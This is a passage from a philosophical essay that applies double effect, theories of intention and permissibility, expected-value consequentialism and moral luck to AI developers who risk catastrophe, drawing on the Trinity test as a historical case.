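Extinction isn't the company's goal, though it would be the goal of a founder who wanted machines to replace humanity. It also can't be the means to the cures, because nobody would be left to cure. The tactical bomber destroys the factory and kills the civilians in the same explosion, whereas the company brings about either the cures or the catastrophe, not both. The philosopher Suzanne Uniacke calls such effects incompatible outcomes. Her example is a parent who throws a child out of a burning building, hoping to save the child's life but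 knowing that the fall might kill the child.

So the company easily satisfies the conditions that concern its intentions. But so does Häggström's taxi driver, who doesn't want to crash and wouldn't be helped by a crash to get anyone home sooner. His offer to jump the bridge is outrageous because the risk is far too great to take for the sake of saving five minutes. Similarly, if it is wrong for the company to go ahead, the reason must be that the risk is out of proportion to the benefits, or that the company has not done enough to reduce it.

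Proportionality is often understood as weighing good against bad, so it depends on how likely and how large the benefits and harms are. Moschella rejects this reading because she thinks basic goods have no common measure. She asks instead whether it is fair to accept the harm, and uses the Golden Rule to decide. A general considering bombing a minor factory in a crowded enemy city should ask whether he would still do it if the factory stood next to a camp full of captured soldiers from his own side. If he wouldn't, he is giving the enemy's civilians too little weight.

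A developer can't use quite the same test, since extinction would kill her own family too. But she can ask whether she would think it fair for a company she has no part in to run this risk with her family's lives. If she would call that company reckless, she needs to explain how her own project is different. Her answer would probably mention the size of the risk or how careful she is, so the facts about risk matter a great deal even on Moschella's reading.

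### Due care

The political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that soldiers must do more than avoid aiming at civilians. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his view, people who foresee that they will cause harm must be willing to take on extra risk themselves, or give up some of the benefit, to minimise that harm. A pilot bombing a factory might have to fly lower to hit it more accurately, even though this makes the plane easier to shoot down.

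We can apply Walzer's requirement to an AI company by looking at what it is willing to give up for safety. Safety work that pays for itself, because customers prefer reliable products, doesn't show that the company is willing to give up anything. A company shows more willingness when it delays a profitable release to finish its tests, or trains a less capable system because it can't yet control a more capable one. Amodei's statement that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely is at least a commitment to make this kind of sacrifice.

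The rules of war that the encyclopedia cites are more specific. Attackers must take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, give effective warning where circumstances permit, and move civilians under their control away from military targets as far as they can. A developer can take precautions and give warnings, and several developers have given them. But an air raid warning is useful because people can go to a shelter, whereas people can't shelter from extinction and a developer can't move them out of its way. She therefore has to rely on making the system itself safer or on not building it.

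For a company with a good aim, double effect raises much the same questions as a theory based on expected outcomes. Unlike such a theory, it requires the company to try to reduce the harm even if the expected benefits already outweigh it.

### Projects that aim at domination

According to double effect, the project of the founders who want to seize political power is harder to justify than that of the company that wants cures, even if both have the same system, safeguards and evidence. This is because the founders' plan works by leaving other people unable to resist.

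An admirable final goal doesn't help the developers. Suppose they want to disempower a population to end its civil war. The peace is good, but the harm is the means to it, so they fail the third condition, as the terror bomber does. The traditional examples are about killing, but Hughes's Kantian argument suggests that taking away people's political power can belong with them. He thinks we use people merely as means when we damage their ability to act for themselves and that damage serves our purposes. He has death and injury in mind, but a system built to make a population powerless does something similar.

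A state that builds a system to disable an invading army's weapons is not in this position, because Anscombe defines the "innocent" as those who are doing no harm, whatever their personal guilt, and attacking soldiers are doing harm. The prohibition protects the people the army came to conquer, and it would also protect the invading country's civilians if the state tried to use the system against them.

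### How finely can we describe the harm?

The founders might answer that they don't intend to harm anyone. They intend only for their system to run the ministries, and if the citizens lose their say in government, that is a side effect. Anscombe objects to this kind of defence in the essay that Patheos quotes. She complains that people had come to treat an intention as something they could produce at will, by "making a little speech to yourself" about what one means to be doing. She says it is nonsense to pretend not to intend the means one has chosen.

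It can be hard to say exactly what an agent intends as a means. Some harms are so close to what the agent does intend that it seems absurd to call them side effects, which philosophers call the problem of closeness. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett pointed out that even the terror bomber doesn't strictly need the civilians to be dead. He needs them to seem dead until the enemy surrenders, and wouldn't mind if they came back to life afterwards. If that makes their deaths a side effect, the doctrine no longer condemns him for intending them.

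Moschella accepts a narrow account of intention. On this account, a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to protect his comrades intends to absorb the blast but doesn't intend to die, however certain his death is. She applies the same account to the case in which someone pushes a fat man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. The pusher needs the man's body to block the track but doesn't need him to die, so this is not intentional killing. She thinks it is wrong anyway, because it is unfair to force him to block the trolley. That may well be right, but then the objection is about fairness, and the case no longer supports the doctrine's distinction between intended and unintended death, as many people would have thought it did.

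Quinn's version avoids this because direct agency requires only that the agent deliberately involve people in his plan and that this harm them. He doesn't have to intend the harm itself. The pusher does this to the fat man, and the terror bomber does it to the civilians, whether or not he needs them to stay dead. The founders do it too, since their plan depends on controlling the citizens. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the soldier on the grenade also involves himself in his plan in a way that kills him, and most people think he acts permissibly. So Quinn's distinction has to be combined with something else, such as the fact that the soldier chooses this for himself.

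For AI developers, closeness matters more for lesser harms than for extinction. The translators' unemployment was easy to call a side effect when the company had no use for it. But if the company sells its system to publishers by promising that they can stop paying translators, the publishers save exactly the money that the translators lose, and it isn't clear whether the company intends only the saving or the loss as well. Extinction doesn't raise this doubt, because it is neither part of the plan to cure diseases nor close to any part of it.

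People's judgments about these cases may not be reliable. The philosopher Joshua Knobe found that we are more likely to call a result intentional if we disapprove of it. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone who diverts a trolley to save a rare wildflower, killing a workman. People may say that this person intended the death, even if they would call it a side effect had the trolley been diverted to save five lives. Similarly, someone who already thinks that a company is wrong to replace translators may be more likely to say that it intends to put them out of work. If so, her view of its intentions can't be her reason for condemning it.

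## The view that intentions do not affect permissibility

Many philosophers reject double effect without believing that only outcomes matter. Judith Jarvis Thomson, T. M. Scanlon and Frances Kamm all think there are things we may not do to people even to bring about a better result, but they deny that a bad intention can make an otherwise permissible act wrong. In *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, McMahan (2009) defends the older view that intentions affect permissibility, but he thinks critics like these have probably made double effect a minority view among moral philosophers. When he was an editor of *Ethics*, he reviewed papers that dismissed it in a footnote.

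If the critics are right, a company that is morally permitted to train a powerful system to cure diseases is also permitted to train it for a worse reason, provided everything else is the same. Both sides allow for special cases. For example, a founder who has promised to act only with a certain aim may do wrong by acting with a different one.

### Thomson's pilot

Thomson (1991), in *Self-Defense*, imagines a pilot ordered to drop bombs on a town with a munitions factory and a children's hospital. If he asks whether he may do it, a believer in double effect apparently has to answer that it depends on whether he would be aiming at the factory or at the children. Thomson finds it absurd that the pilot should decide by "looking inward for the intention with which he would be dropping them". He needs facts about the factory, the hospital and the war, none of which depend on his reasons.

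Her next example is Alfred, who wants his sick wife to die sooner. He buys what he thinks is poison, but it is the only cure for her illness. Thomson thinks it is permissible for him to give it to her, because she needs it to live. It would be strange if his wife had to go without the cure because he is a bad man.

However, Alfred is also wrong about the facts. Suppose he loved his wife and had good reason to think the cure was poison. We would be just as puzzled about whether he may give it to her, although his intentions would be fine. McMahan explains this by saying that "permissible" has several senses, because we can judge an act by the agent's beliefs, by her evidence, or by the facts. On this account, we can learn little about intention from Alfred's case.

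Another of Thomson's cases avoids this difficulty. Scanlon describes it in his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*. A dying patient in great pain wants the only drug that will relieve it, which will also kill him. His doctor dislikes him and is glad that the drug will kill him. She is right about what the drug will do, and a kinder doctor would give him the same dose. Thomson thinks that her malice is a serious fault but that she may still give him the drug. Otherwise the patient would have to wait in pain until a doctor with better intentions came on duty.

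Thomson believes that we go wrong about such cases by confusing wrongness with fault. She thinks that people can do wrong without being at fault, and that Alfred is gravely at fault without doing wrong. From this she infers that intention can't affect permissibility. But her inference assumes that Alfred's intention matters morally only because it puts him at fault, which her opponents deny. Warren Quinn, for example, thought that people have a stronger right against intended harm than against harm as a side effect. If so, a bad intention can wrong the victim as well as reflect badly on the agent.

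McMahan agrees with Thomson that people usually shouldn't examine their intentions to find out what they may do. Someone who wants to act permissibly often has no settled intention until she has decided what is permissible. But suppose the pilot already intends to kill the children to frighten their government into surrendering, and he asks whether he may drop the bombs for that reason. Thomson agrees that this reason can't justify killing them. McMahan therefore thinks it makes perfect sense to tell him that he may not act on it.

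The pilot may have been asking a different question, though. If the factory is important enough to justify the raid, he could reply that somebody ought to drop these bombs, and that he is the one in the plane. McMahan answers that the pilot ought to drop them in order to destroy the factory. This answer works only if the pilot has some control over his reasons.

### Whether we can choose our reasons

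On Scanlon's view, questions of permissibility are about which of our options we may choose, and we can't choose what to see as a reason. He imagines a woman who saves a man she hates. She does it only to keep his heir, her political opponent, from spending the inheritance on a campaign. Clearly she may save the man. If someone objects that she ought to save him out of concern for him, Scanlon answers that she can't just choose to have that concern.

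McMahan gives two replies. He points out that there is nothing wrong with wanting to keep money out of an opponent's campaign, so the woman's aim is merely unattractive. Defenders of double effect forbid us to act on wrongful aims, but they don't require admirable ones. (They don't object to people who refrain from stealing only because they are afraid of prison.)

His other reply is more damaging to Scanlon. Suppose a man could save a stranger's life with almost no sacrifice. He would gain nothing by it and is completely indifferent to her, so her need is the only reason he has to save her. If he can't choose to see it as a reason, he can't choose to save her, and it seems to follow that he does nothing wrong by letting her die. Hardly anyone would accept this. We would say that he should have thought harder about what her death meant, and we could say much the same to the pilot.

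In *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, Lillehammer (2010) adds that Scanlon doesn't think people must be able to act differently before we can blame them. It is unclear why he should be stricter about permissibility.

In *It's Not the Thought that Counts*, Markoč (2016) defends Scanlon's view that intentions are in themselves irrelevant to permissibility. But he rejects both the argument from choice and the argument that it would be odd to consult one's intentions. He thinks the best evidence for the view is that nobody has given a good enough reason to think that intentions matter.

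### Scanlon's hospital cases

Scanlon also tries to explain why so many people have thought that intentions matter. In his first case, Drug Shortage, six patients have the same fatal disease. The hospital has enough medicine to cure five of them, but the sixth patient's illness is so advanced that he would need all of it. Everyone agrees that the hospital may save the five.

In Transplant, the five need organs instead. A healthy man has come in for a check-up and expects an inoculation. A doctor could give him a lethal injection and use his organs to save the five. Everyone agrees that this would be wrong. A natural explanation is that the doctor would be killing the man, whereas in Drug Shortage she only lets someone die.

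The third case combines the other two. Five patients need organs, and the sixth has the disease from Drug Shortage. The hospital has the medicine he needs, and nobody else needs it. But if he dies of his illness, his organs will save the five. Scanlon says everyone he has discussed this with thinks the hospital must treat him. Yet if the hospital refused, it would be withholding the drug from him, just as it does from the sixth patient in Drug Shortage. The intention may seem to be the only difference, because in the combined case the hospital wants him to die.

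Scanlon thinks the difference lies in the justification. We have a duty to give people the treatment they need, but it has exceptions. There is an exception if other patients need the same medicine more urgently or in greater numbers, but their need for this patient's organs does not justify one. If it did, our bodies would be resources on which everyone had an equal claim, and Scanlon thinks people could reasonably reject any principle with that implication.

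We can check his explanation by changing the doctors' reasons. Suppose the doctor in Drug Shortage hates the sixth patient and is delighted that there isn't enough medicine for him. It still seems permissible for her to treat the five. Now suppose the doctor in the combined case withholds the medicine out of laziness, without thinking about anyone's organs. This is still wrong. In both cases, our verdict seems to depend on whether there is a good enough reason to withhold the drug, not on whether the doctor wants the patient to die.

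Scanlon thinks we use moral principles both to decide what to do and, afterwards, to criticise how someone decided. Suppose I am thinking of breaking a promise to make some money. If you want to talk me out of it, you will remind me that I promised, not tell me that it would be wrong because I would be aiming at my own profit. But once I have broken the promise, you might fairly complain that I put profit first. That complaint is about my reasoning, which was bad because the promise was a decisive reason against what I did. Scanlon thinks that people who believe in double effect mistake this kind of criticism for an explanation of why the act was wrong.

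He treats the two bombers in the same way. In war, soldiers may use deadly force for a military objective if they take enough care and the civilian deaths are proportionate. The raid on the factory has such an objective. The terror raid is wrong, whatever the pilot intends, because it only kills civilians and so has no military objective.

McMahan reports a counterexample by the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen. A bomber kills civilians to demoralise the enemy's soldiers, who then desert in large numbers. Mass desertion is a military advantage, so Scanlon's principle seems to permit the raid, although most people would call it terrorism. Scanlon could add that the advantage must not come from the deaths of civilians. He suggests roughly this constraint in his paper, where he says that the usefulness of someone's death to others can't justify an exception to the rule against killing.

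But he sees a problem with it. In a case of Thomson's, a runaway trolley is heading towards five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track where it will hit one man. The side track loops back to the five, so turning the trolley saves them only because the man's body stops it. Thomson and Scanlon think the bystander may turn it, but the constraint seems to forbid this. McMahan thinks she may not turn it. He asks us to suppose that, after turning the trolley, she finds she could free the man in time. Surely she must free him, even though she needs him on the track to save the five. If she must let him escape, McMahan doesn't see how she could be entitled to send the trolley at him.

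### What an act means

Scanlon thinks intentions still matter because they determine what he calls the meaning of an act, which is the significance, for the agent and for other people, of her willingness to do it for her particular reason. Lillehammer illustrates this with a mafioso who occasionally pays for his dinner because he feels like showing off. He acts permissibly, since he gives the restaurant owner what he owes. But the owner learns from the way he pays that the mafioso has no respect for him, and would be foolish to treat him as a friend.

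Scanlon holds that when we blame someone for what her act means, we conclude that her reasons have damaged her relationship with us or with others, and change our attitude to her accordingly. So an engineer who discovers that her company's founder wants power for himself can reasonably stop trusting him before he has done anything impermissible.

An act's meaning can also affect its permissibility indirectly. If a man pretends to care about a rich aunt's health so that she will leave him her money, he wrongs her by misleading her. In a similar case, Scanlon imagines a man who tells a close friend about his plans to run for office. If the friend intends to run for the same office, she shouldn't let him go on talking. In these cases the intention matters because someone else is relying on a false belief about it. A founder who wants power but recruits researchers by talking about cures wrongs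 them in the same way, even if the system he builds is harmless.

Lillehammer doubts that every case fits this pattern. Suppose I tell your friends, truthfully, that the judges of a talent contest threw you out in the first round, and I do it purely to humiliate you. This seems wrong because of why I do it. Scanlon might say I am taking advantage of your vulnerability or making your life worse. But Lillehammer asks us to imagine that you are so used to my bullying that you no longer care. Even then, you can think I shouldn't have tried to humiliate you.

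This is a good objection, but it may have little bearing on AI. If I didn't aim to humiliate you, I would be doing something else, perhaps just telling a tactless story. By contrast, training a model is the same kind of act whether the developer wants to cure people or to rule them.

### Can the victims object to the agent's reasons?

Kamm considers the question from the victims' point of view. Suppose that bombing a factory would be permissible even though it would kill some civilians, and that the only available pilot would do it because he wants the civilians dead. She thinks the civilians have no right that he act for a better reason. His motive doesn't increase the harm to them or make the factory less important, so nothing that happens to them is a ground for calling off the raid.

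Kamm gives a deliberately horrible example in her book *Ethics for Enemies*. A nation wants to kill children as an end in itself, but it also wants to escape punishment, so it kills them only when it has a proper justification for the attack. For instance, it might bomb a building full of Nazi soldiers because children live nearby, when a resistance group could permissibly bomb the same building. Kamm thinks the nation also acts permissibly.

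A reviewer of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replies that this nation also intends to comply with the rules of war. If the rules were looser, it would kill more children. The reviewer suggests that its intention to comply cancels out the moral effect of its intention to kill, so the example doesn't show that the intention to kill has no effect of its own. Giving the nation credit for obeying rules only because it fears punishment is a little odd. But if the reviewer is right, even someone who thinks intentions matter could accept that a power-hungry company acts permissibly as long as it deliberately keeps to good rules.

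McMahan objects that Kamm's argument proves too much, and tries to show this with a case he calls the Altruistic Killer. An enemy is about to murder an innocent man. You could stop her by shooting her, but your gun's recoil would break several of your bones. This injury is serious enough that you are permitted to let the murder happen. You are unusually generous and would normally accept the broken bones, but you know that if this man dies, his organs can save several other people, so you decide not to save him. Then you realise that the enemy might damage his organs. To prevent this, you shoot him in the head yourself, which breaks your bones.

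The man would have died at the same moment anyway, and it makes no difference to him who shoots him. By Kamm's reasoning, he seems to have no ground for objecting to your killing him. Yet most people think that you may not kill him, even though you were permitted to let him die. Kamm and Thomson have reason to agree, because they accept that killing is often worse than letting die. So they seem to need to grant the man a right not to be killed by you, even though your killing him leaves him no worse off. McMahan argues that if he can have such a right, perhaps he can also have a stronger right against being killed as a means than against being killed as a side effect.

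Some cases point the other way. In Bernard Williams's well-known example, a traveller can save nineteen villagers from execution by shooting a twentieth, whom the soldiers would otherwise have shot too. Most people think he may do this, and McMahan admits that he hasn't fully explained the difference between the cases. Even if the Altruistic Killer acts wrongly, a critic can say that killing and letting die are different acts, whereas the two bombers do the same thing for different reasons. McMahan's case weakens Kamm's argument, but we still need some reason to think that intention matters.

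The philosopher Ralph Wedgwood suggests that we are more fully involved, as agents, in bringing about harms we intend than harms we merely foresee. McMahan relies more on how well the principle fits our other beliefs, including the belief that terrorism is worse than a just war that kills as many civilians. He concedes that if he were designing morality from scratch, it might not occur to him to make intentions relevant. But he thinks it is better to keep one simple explanation of these beliefs than to look, as Scanlon does, for a separate exception or prohibition in each case.

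### What people judge to be wrong

McMahan's argument depends on beliefs that most people share, so it matters what people actually think. The psychologist Fiery Cushman studied this in *Crime and Punishment* (2008). He gave people short stories and separately varied whether someone wanted to cause harm, whether she believed she would cause it, and whether the harm happened. In one story, a student welding metal in a sculpture class might burn her partner's hand.

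When participants judged whether an act was wrong or permissible, they relied mainly on the person's state of mind. When they judged how much blame or punishment the person deserved, they also considered whether the person had caused harm. Cushman found that when someone tried to harm a victim and failed, participants assigned less blame and punishment if the victim then suffered the same harm from an unrelated cause than if no harm occurred. Their judgments of wrongness did not show this effect.

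Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery tested part of this account in *No Luck for Moral Luck* (2019). When they asked the same people to compare a lucky agent with an unlucky one, the great majority judged their acts equally wrong and the agents equally blameworthy, though outcomes had more influence on judgments of punishment. When each participant saw only one of the two cases, the outcome affected all the judgments, apparently because people who read about a bad result thought it had been more likely. These findings support Cushman's claim that punishment is especially sensitive to outcomes, but not his grouping of blame with punishment.

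These experiments count against the idea that ordinary people find it absurd to consider someone's state of mind when judging whether an act is permissible. But they give little support to double effect. Someone who believes she will burn her partner's hand may want to burn it or may not care, and double effect requires a moral difference between the two. Thomson and Scanlon can agree that it is wrong to go ahead when you believe you will injure someone for no good reason.

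A survey also can't settle whether the participants are right. Thomson thinks people confuse a bad act with a bad agent, and if that confusion is common, it should show up in the answers. But she and Scanlon also rely on their own reactions to cases about pilots and doctors, so they can't reasonably dismiss everyone else's.

### Two laboratories

Suppose two AI laboratories train the same system, with identical safeguards and the same evidence about its dangers. The founders of one want to benefit humanity, while the founders of the other want political power for themselves. If we consider only the steps both have taken, Thomson, Scanlon and Kamm should give both laboratories the same verdict. If the risks are small enough for the first to go ahead, the second may go ahead too, and if the risks are too large, the first laboratory's concern for humanity doesn't make its work permissible.

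McMahan can say that only the second laboratory acts wrongly, because its founders train the system in order to dominate people. He would have a weaker objection to founders who merely want to be rich. Wanting money, like wanting to keep money out of an opponent's campaign, isn't admirable, but it isn't wrong if the means are acceptable.

Even if an aim cannot make an act wrong by itself, intentions still matter indirectly, because they help to predict what people will do next. Scanlon accepts this and calls it predictive significance. Suppose that each laboratory's system has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by accident. The well-meaning laboratory also has a 1 percent chance of later using its system to seize power, and the other has a 30 percent chance. If these dangers are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 2 percent for the first laboratory and about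 31 percent for the second. Someone who thinks that aims do not matter in themselves can still conclude that only the second laboratory must stop, because its founders' aim makes them more likely to seize power.

To find out whether we think intentions matter directly, we have to remove this difference. Imagine that an independent body controls access to both systems, so that neither laboratory could ever use its system to seize power. The ambitious founders train theirs because they wrongly think they will get around the controls. The two laboratories now pose the same risk. If it still seems wrong for the founders to go ahead, we agree with McMahan that their aim matters directly. We agree with Thomson if they seem only to be bad people doing something harmless.

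*Scanlon on Permissibility and Double Effect*, a 2012 paper, suggests another way the laboratories might differ. It argues that permissibility depends on the agent's actual beliefs, and that she must believe her act will have the consequences that justify it. A laboratory that copied its rival's safeguards without asking whether they made the system safe enough would fail this requirement, even if the safeguards were sufficient. But the ambitious founders might meet it, since they could know that their system will cure diseases and not care.

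Kamm extends her view to nations. *War for the Wrong Reasons* (Blum and Goldberg 2014) reports her argument that a nation can rightly start a war for bad reasons if, among other conditions, fighting it properly would achieve a goal that counts as a just cause. In one of her examples, a country called Weden attacks German forces in Norway because it wants Norwegian oil, and as a result Germany gives up its aggression and genocide. If Kamm is right, a company could permissibly build a system that does enough good to justify its risks, even if the company only wants to make money.

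A state that has to decide which laboratories may operate can largely set aside whether intentions directly affect permissibility, even if McMahan is right that they do. He imagines a commander choosing between two pilots for a justified raid on a military target next to a hospital. One has the right intention but would probably miss. The other is an excellent pilot whose only reason for flying the mission would be to kill the children in the hospital. McMahan thinks that the second pilot would act impermissibly but that the commander may send him anyway, because preventing harm matters far more than preventing wrongdoing. By the same reasoning, the state may prefer a careful laboratory with selfish founders to a careless one with well-meaning founders, provided that the state can stop the selfish founders from using the system to take power. To judge whether it can, the state has to consider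 how hard they would try, which depends partly on their aims.

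## Actual outcomes and expected outcomes

McMahan's commander sends the pilot with the worse intention because fewer people will be harmed that way. A consequentialist would say that only such effects matter morally. On this view, an act is right or wrong because of how things go for everyone it affects, compared with how they would have gone otherwise. If an AI system kills a billion people, its founders' hope of curing cancer doesn't make that outcome any better, and a company's greed doesn't reduce the good its drug does by saving a million. Consequentialists can still value kindness, since kind people usually do more good.

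Thomson and Scanlon would disagree, but a consequentialist will ask them why it is good to refuse to harm someone if more people die as a result.

### Mill on intention and motive

John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism*, says that someone who saves a drowning man does what is right, whether he acts from duty or hopes to be paid. The clergyman J. Llewellyn Davies objected with the case of a tyrant whose enemy jumps into the sea to escape him. The tyrant pulls his enemy out to torture him. Davies thought it would be odd to call this rescue morally right.

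Mill replied in a footnote that Davies had confused motive with intention. He wrote that "the morality of the action depends entirely upon the intention", meaning "what the agent wills to do". The motive is the feeling that makes the agent will it, and it affects whether he acts rightly only if it changes what he does.

Mill's reasoning here is quite different from Kant's, even though his conclusion sounds Kantian. He thinks the tyrant and the ordinary rescuer are doing different things. For the tyrant, pulling the man out is only the first step of a longer act, which is far worse for the victim than drowning. We need to know the tyrant's intention to know which act we are judging, but that act is wrong because of what it does to the victim. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill* quotes an 1838 essay in which Mill says that the morality of actions depends on "the consequences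 which they tend to produce". For Kant, by contrast, a maxim can fail even if acting on it would have excellent results.

Mill also thinks motives matter a great deal to our opinion of the agent, especially if they reveal a disposition likely to lead to useful or harmful acts. So if two companies sell the same medical model, one out of compassion and the other out of greed, he would say they are doing the same thing, though we might trust the compassionate one more. Founders who train a model as the first step in seizing power are doing something different, and we have to judge their whole plan.

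But suppose the tyrant drops dead as soon as his enemy is safely on deck. His plan was atrocious, but its only result was that a man didn't drown. We can still condemn the rescue if we judge it by what acts of this kind tend to produce, but if we judge it by what actually happened, it seems we should be glad he did it and call it right.

### Jackson's three drugs

Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, distinguishes two consequentialist views about which act is right. Objectivists, such as G. E. Moore, think the right act is the one that would actually have the best results. Prospectivists, such as J. J. C. Smart, think it is the best one given what the agent can know, which usually means the one with the highest expected value.

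Mason imagines driving up to a junction in the middle of the night, when there are hardly ever other cars. If she speeds through, she can send an email before the London stock exchange opens and perhaps save many people a lot of money, but there is a small chance of a fatal crash. Suppose no car is coming. An objectivist will say that the possibility of a crash therefore doesn't count against speeding, but a prospectivist will say that Mason still has to consider the risk, because she can't know that the road is empty.

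The best-known argument for prospectivism is an example by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it but won't cure it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

Jackson gives no numbers, but we can assign a value of 0 to leaving John untreated, 80 to relief, 100 to a complete cure and −10,000 to death.

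| Drug | Possible results | Expected value | Chance that it is actually the best drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% relief, 5% no effect | 0.95 × 80 = 76 | 0% |
| B | 50% cure, 50% death | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−10,000) = −4,950 | 50% |
| C | 50% cure, 50% death | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−10,000) = −4,950 | 50% |

Jill knows that A isn't the best drug, since one of the others would cure John. But she obviously ought to prescribe A. This conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact values assigned to the outcomes. With even odds, B would have a higher expected value than A only if death were valued above 52, which would make killing John better than leaving his rash untreated.

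Even if Jill were 99 percent sure that B was the cure, its expected value would be −1, and A would still be better. On these numbers, she would have to be about 99.8 percent sure for B to be the better choice. So a developer can't justify a dangerous project just by saying that it will probably turn out for the best. The developer may have an option like drug A, perhaps a narrower system for medical research, that is the right choice even though it almost certainly won't do as much good as the ambitious system would if all went well.

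Some objectivists are not convinced. According to Mason, Fred Feldman describes a similar case and insists that the right thing to do is whatever would actually be best. He also argues that the worry that utilitarianism is impractical is not a good reason for utilitarians to turn to expected utility. A busy doctor can't tell which option will have the best results, and she also can't list every option with the probability and value of each result.

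Another objectivist, Peter Graham, points out that when we get new information about a choice, we think we are learning what we ought to have done all along. If a well-informed colleague tells Jill that she should prescribe B, she won't answer that this is false on her evidence. Mason thinks the colleague's "you should" is short for a claim about what the colleague's evidence supports, and that Jill would naturally ask to see that evidence. Mason grants that we use "ought" in more than one sense. Jill could later say both that she should have given John drug B and that she was right to give him A.

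Mason argues that Jill should obviously prescribe A because she shouldn't take a substantial risk of killing her patient. Mason concludes that risk is part of what makes acts right or wrong. An objectivist can still say that Jill acts sensibly but wrongly. It is strange, though, to call an act wrong when every conscientious doctor would do it.

### A developer who gets away with it

Suppose a developer trains a system that, on her evidence, has a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction. The system turns out to cure several diseases and harm nobody. Was it permissible to train it?

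For an objectivist, she acted rightly if and only if no alternative would have gone better. If a cheaper system would have produced the same cures just as quickly, she should have built that one. The 10 percent is irrelevant, but if the same system had killed everyone, she would have acted wrongly.

A prospectivist gives the same verdict in both cases, because the developer's success doesn't make her decision any better. The verdict depends on whether the benefits she could expect were worth a 10 percent risk, and on what she could expect from safer options.

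Judging an act by its results is especially awkward when the act risks extinction. If someone on each of a hundred planets like ours took an independent 10 percent risk of killing everyone, people on about ninety of the planets would survive to see that the gamble had worked, but no one would be left on the rest to see that it had failed. This doesn't refute objectivism, since an act can be wrong even if nobody is left to say so. But people who survive such a gamble learn very little from the fact that it worked.

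An objectivist can still call the lucky developer reckless and blame her, just as Thomson thinks Alfred is gravely at fault although he does nothing wrong. So the two views may disagree less about the developer than about the meaning of "permissible". But then we need to know whether she deserves less blame than an equally reckless developer whose system kills people.

This is the problem of moral luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) defines moral luck as occurring when we correctly judge someone for something that depends in large part on factors beyond her control. Bernard Williams, who introduced the phrase, expected it to sound like a contradiction. Thomas Nagel's essay *Moral Luck* starts from Kant's view that luck can't affect the worth of a good will, but our ordinary reactions don't fit this view. Nagel imagines a driver who has failed to have his brakes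 checked. If a child runs into the road and he can't stop in time, he will blame himself for the child's death, but if no child appears, he has only a little negligence to blame himself for. Yet he is equally negligent in both cases, and he can't control whether a child runs into the road.

Williams's example is a version of the painter Gauguin, who leaves his family to paint in Tahiti without knowing whether he will be any good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williams thinks that our judgment of Gauguin will depend on whether he succeeds. An AI founder who expects history to vindicate her is likewise hoping that success will justify her decision. But Gauguin's family would still be alive to complain if he failed, while a failure with advanced AI might leave no one to complain.

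Luck may affect our moral judgments partly because we don't think about what else could have happened. Nautilus' *How Considering False Histories Changes Our Moral Judgments* describes a 2014 study in which people read about a man who throws a brick off a bridge onto a freeway but can't see where it will land. They recommended a harsher punishment if the brick hurt someone, but became more lenient after imagining how it might have missed. Similarly, most people in Kneer and Machery's experiments blamed a lucky agent and an unlucky one equally when they compared the two. To judge the successful developer fairly, we should imagine the one-in-ten chance that things had gone the other way.

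### The Trinity test

The Manhattan Project is the best-known case in which people seriously discussed whether their own experiment might end life on Earth. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, setting off a reaction that would spread through the atmosphere. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, describe how J. Robert Oppenheimer then took a train to see Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. They concluded that ruling out such a reaction would take more experiments. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, they also decided to continue work on the bomb because German scientists might be building one too.

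Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, calculated that igniting the atmosphere was extremely unlikely. Fusing nitrogen releases energy, but hot air also radiates energy away, and the reaction dies out if the air loses energy faster than fusion releases it. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller found that the air always loses energy faster. They had no measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they estimated this from the size of the nuclei. Experiments in the 1950s, for which Oak Ridge National Laboratory built a special accelerator, showed that the nuclei fuse less readily than they had estimated, so the danger was even smaller than they had assumed.

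Konopinski and his colleagues ended their report by calling for further work. Häggström writes as though those in charge had this report before the test, but Wiescher and Langanke date it to 1946, the year after. The reasoning seems to be older. According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), Konopinski had already shown that igniting the atmosphere was impossible when Enrico Fermi, hours before the test, jokingly took bets on whether it would destroy the world. In a 1991 interview included in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe remembers being completely certain that the atmosphere was safe and worrying only that a part he had helped to design might not work.

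Compton may have been less certain. *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* (Yiu, 2020) quotes a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. According to Buck, he would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of the explosion vaporizing the Earth had been more than about three in a million, but the figure came out slightly lower. Roughly 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths.

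When Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, revived this story in 1975, Bethe rejected it. He wrote that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", and that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, agrees that no meaningful calculation could have produced the figure, since the 1946 report gives no basis for deriving a probability. But as far as Kent knows, Compton never corrected Buck, although the article made him look as if he had gambled with humanity's future. Kent infers from this that Compton probably did give Buck the figure. When Kent contacted Bethe through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head", which doesn't fit very well with Bethe's earlier claim that the mistake was Buck's.

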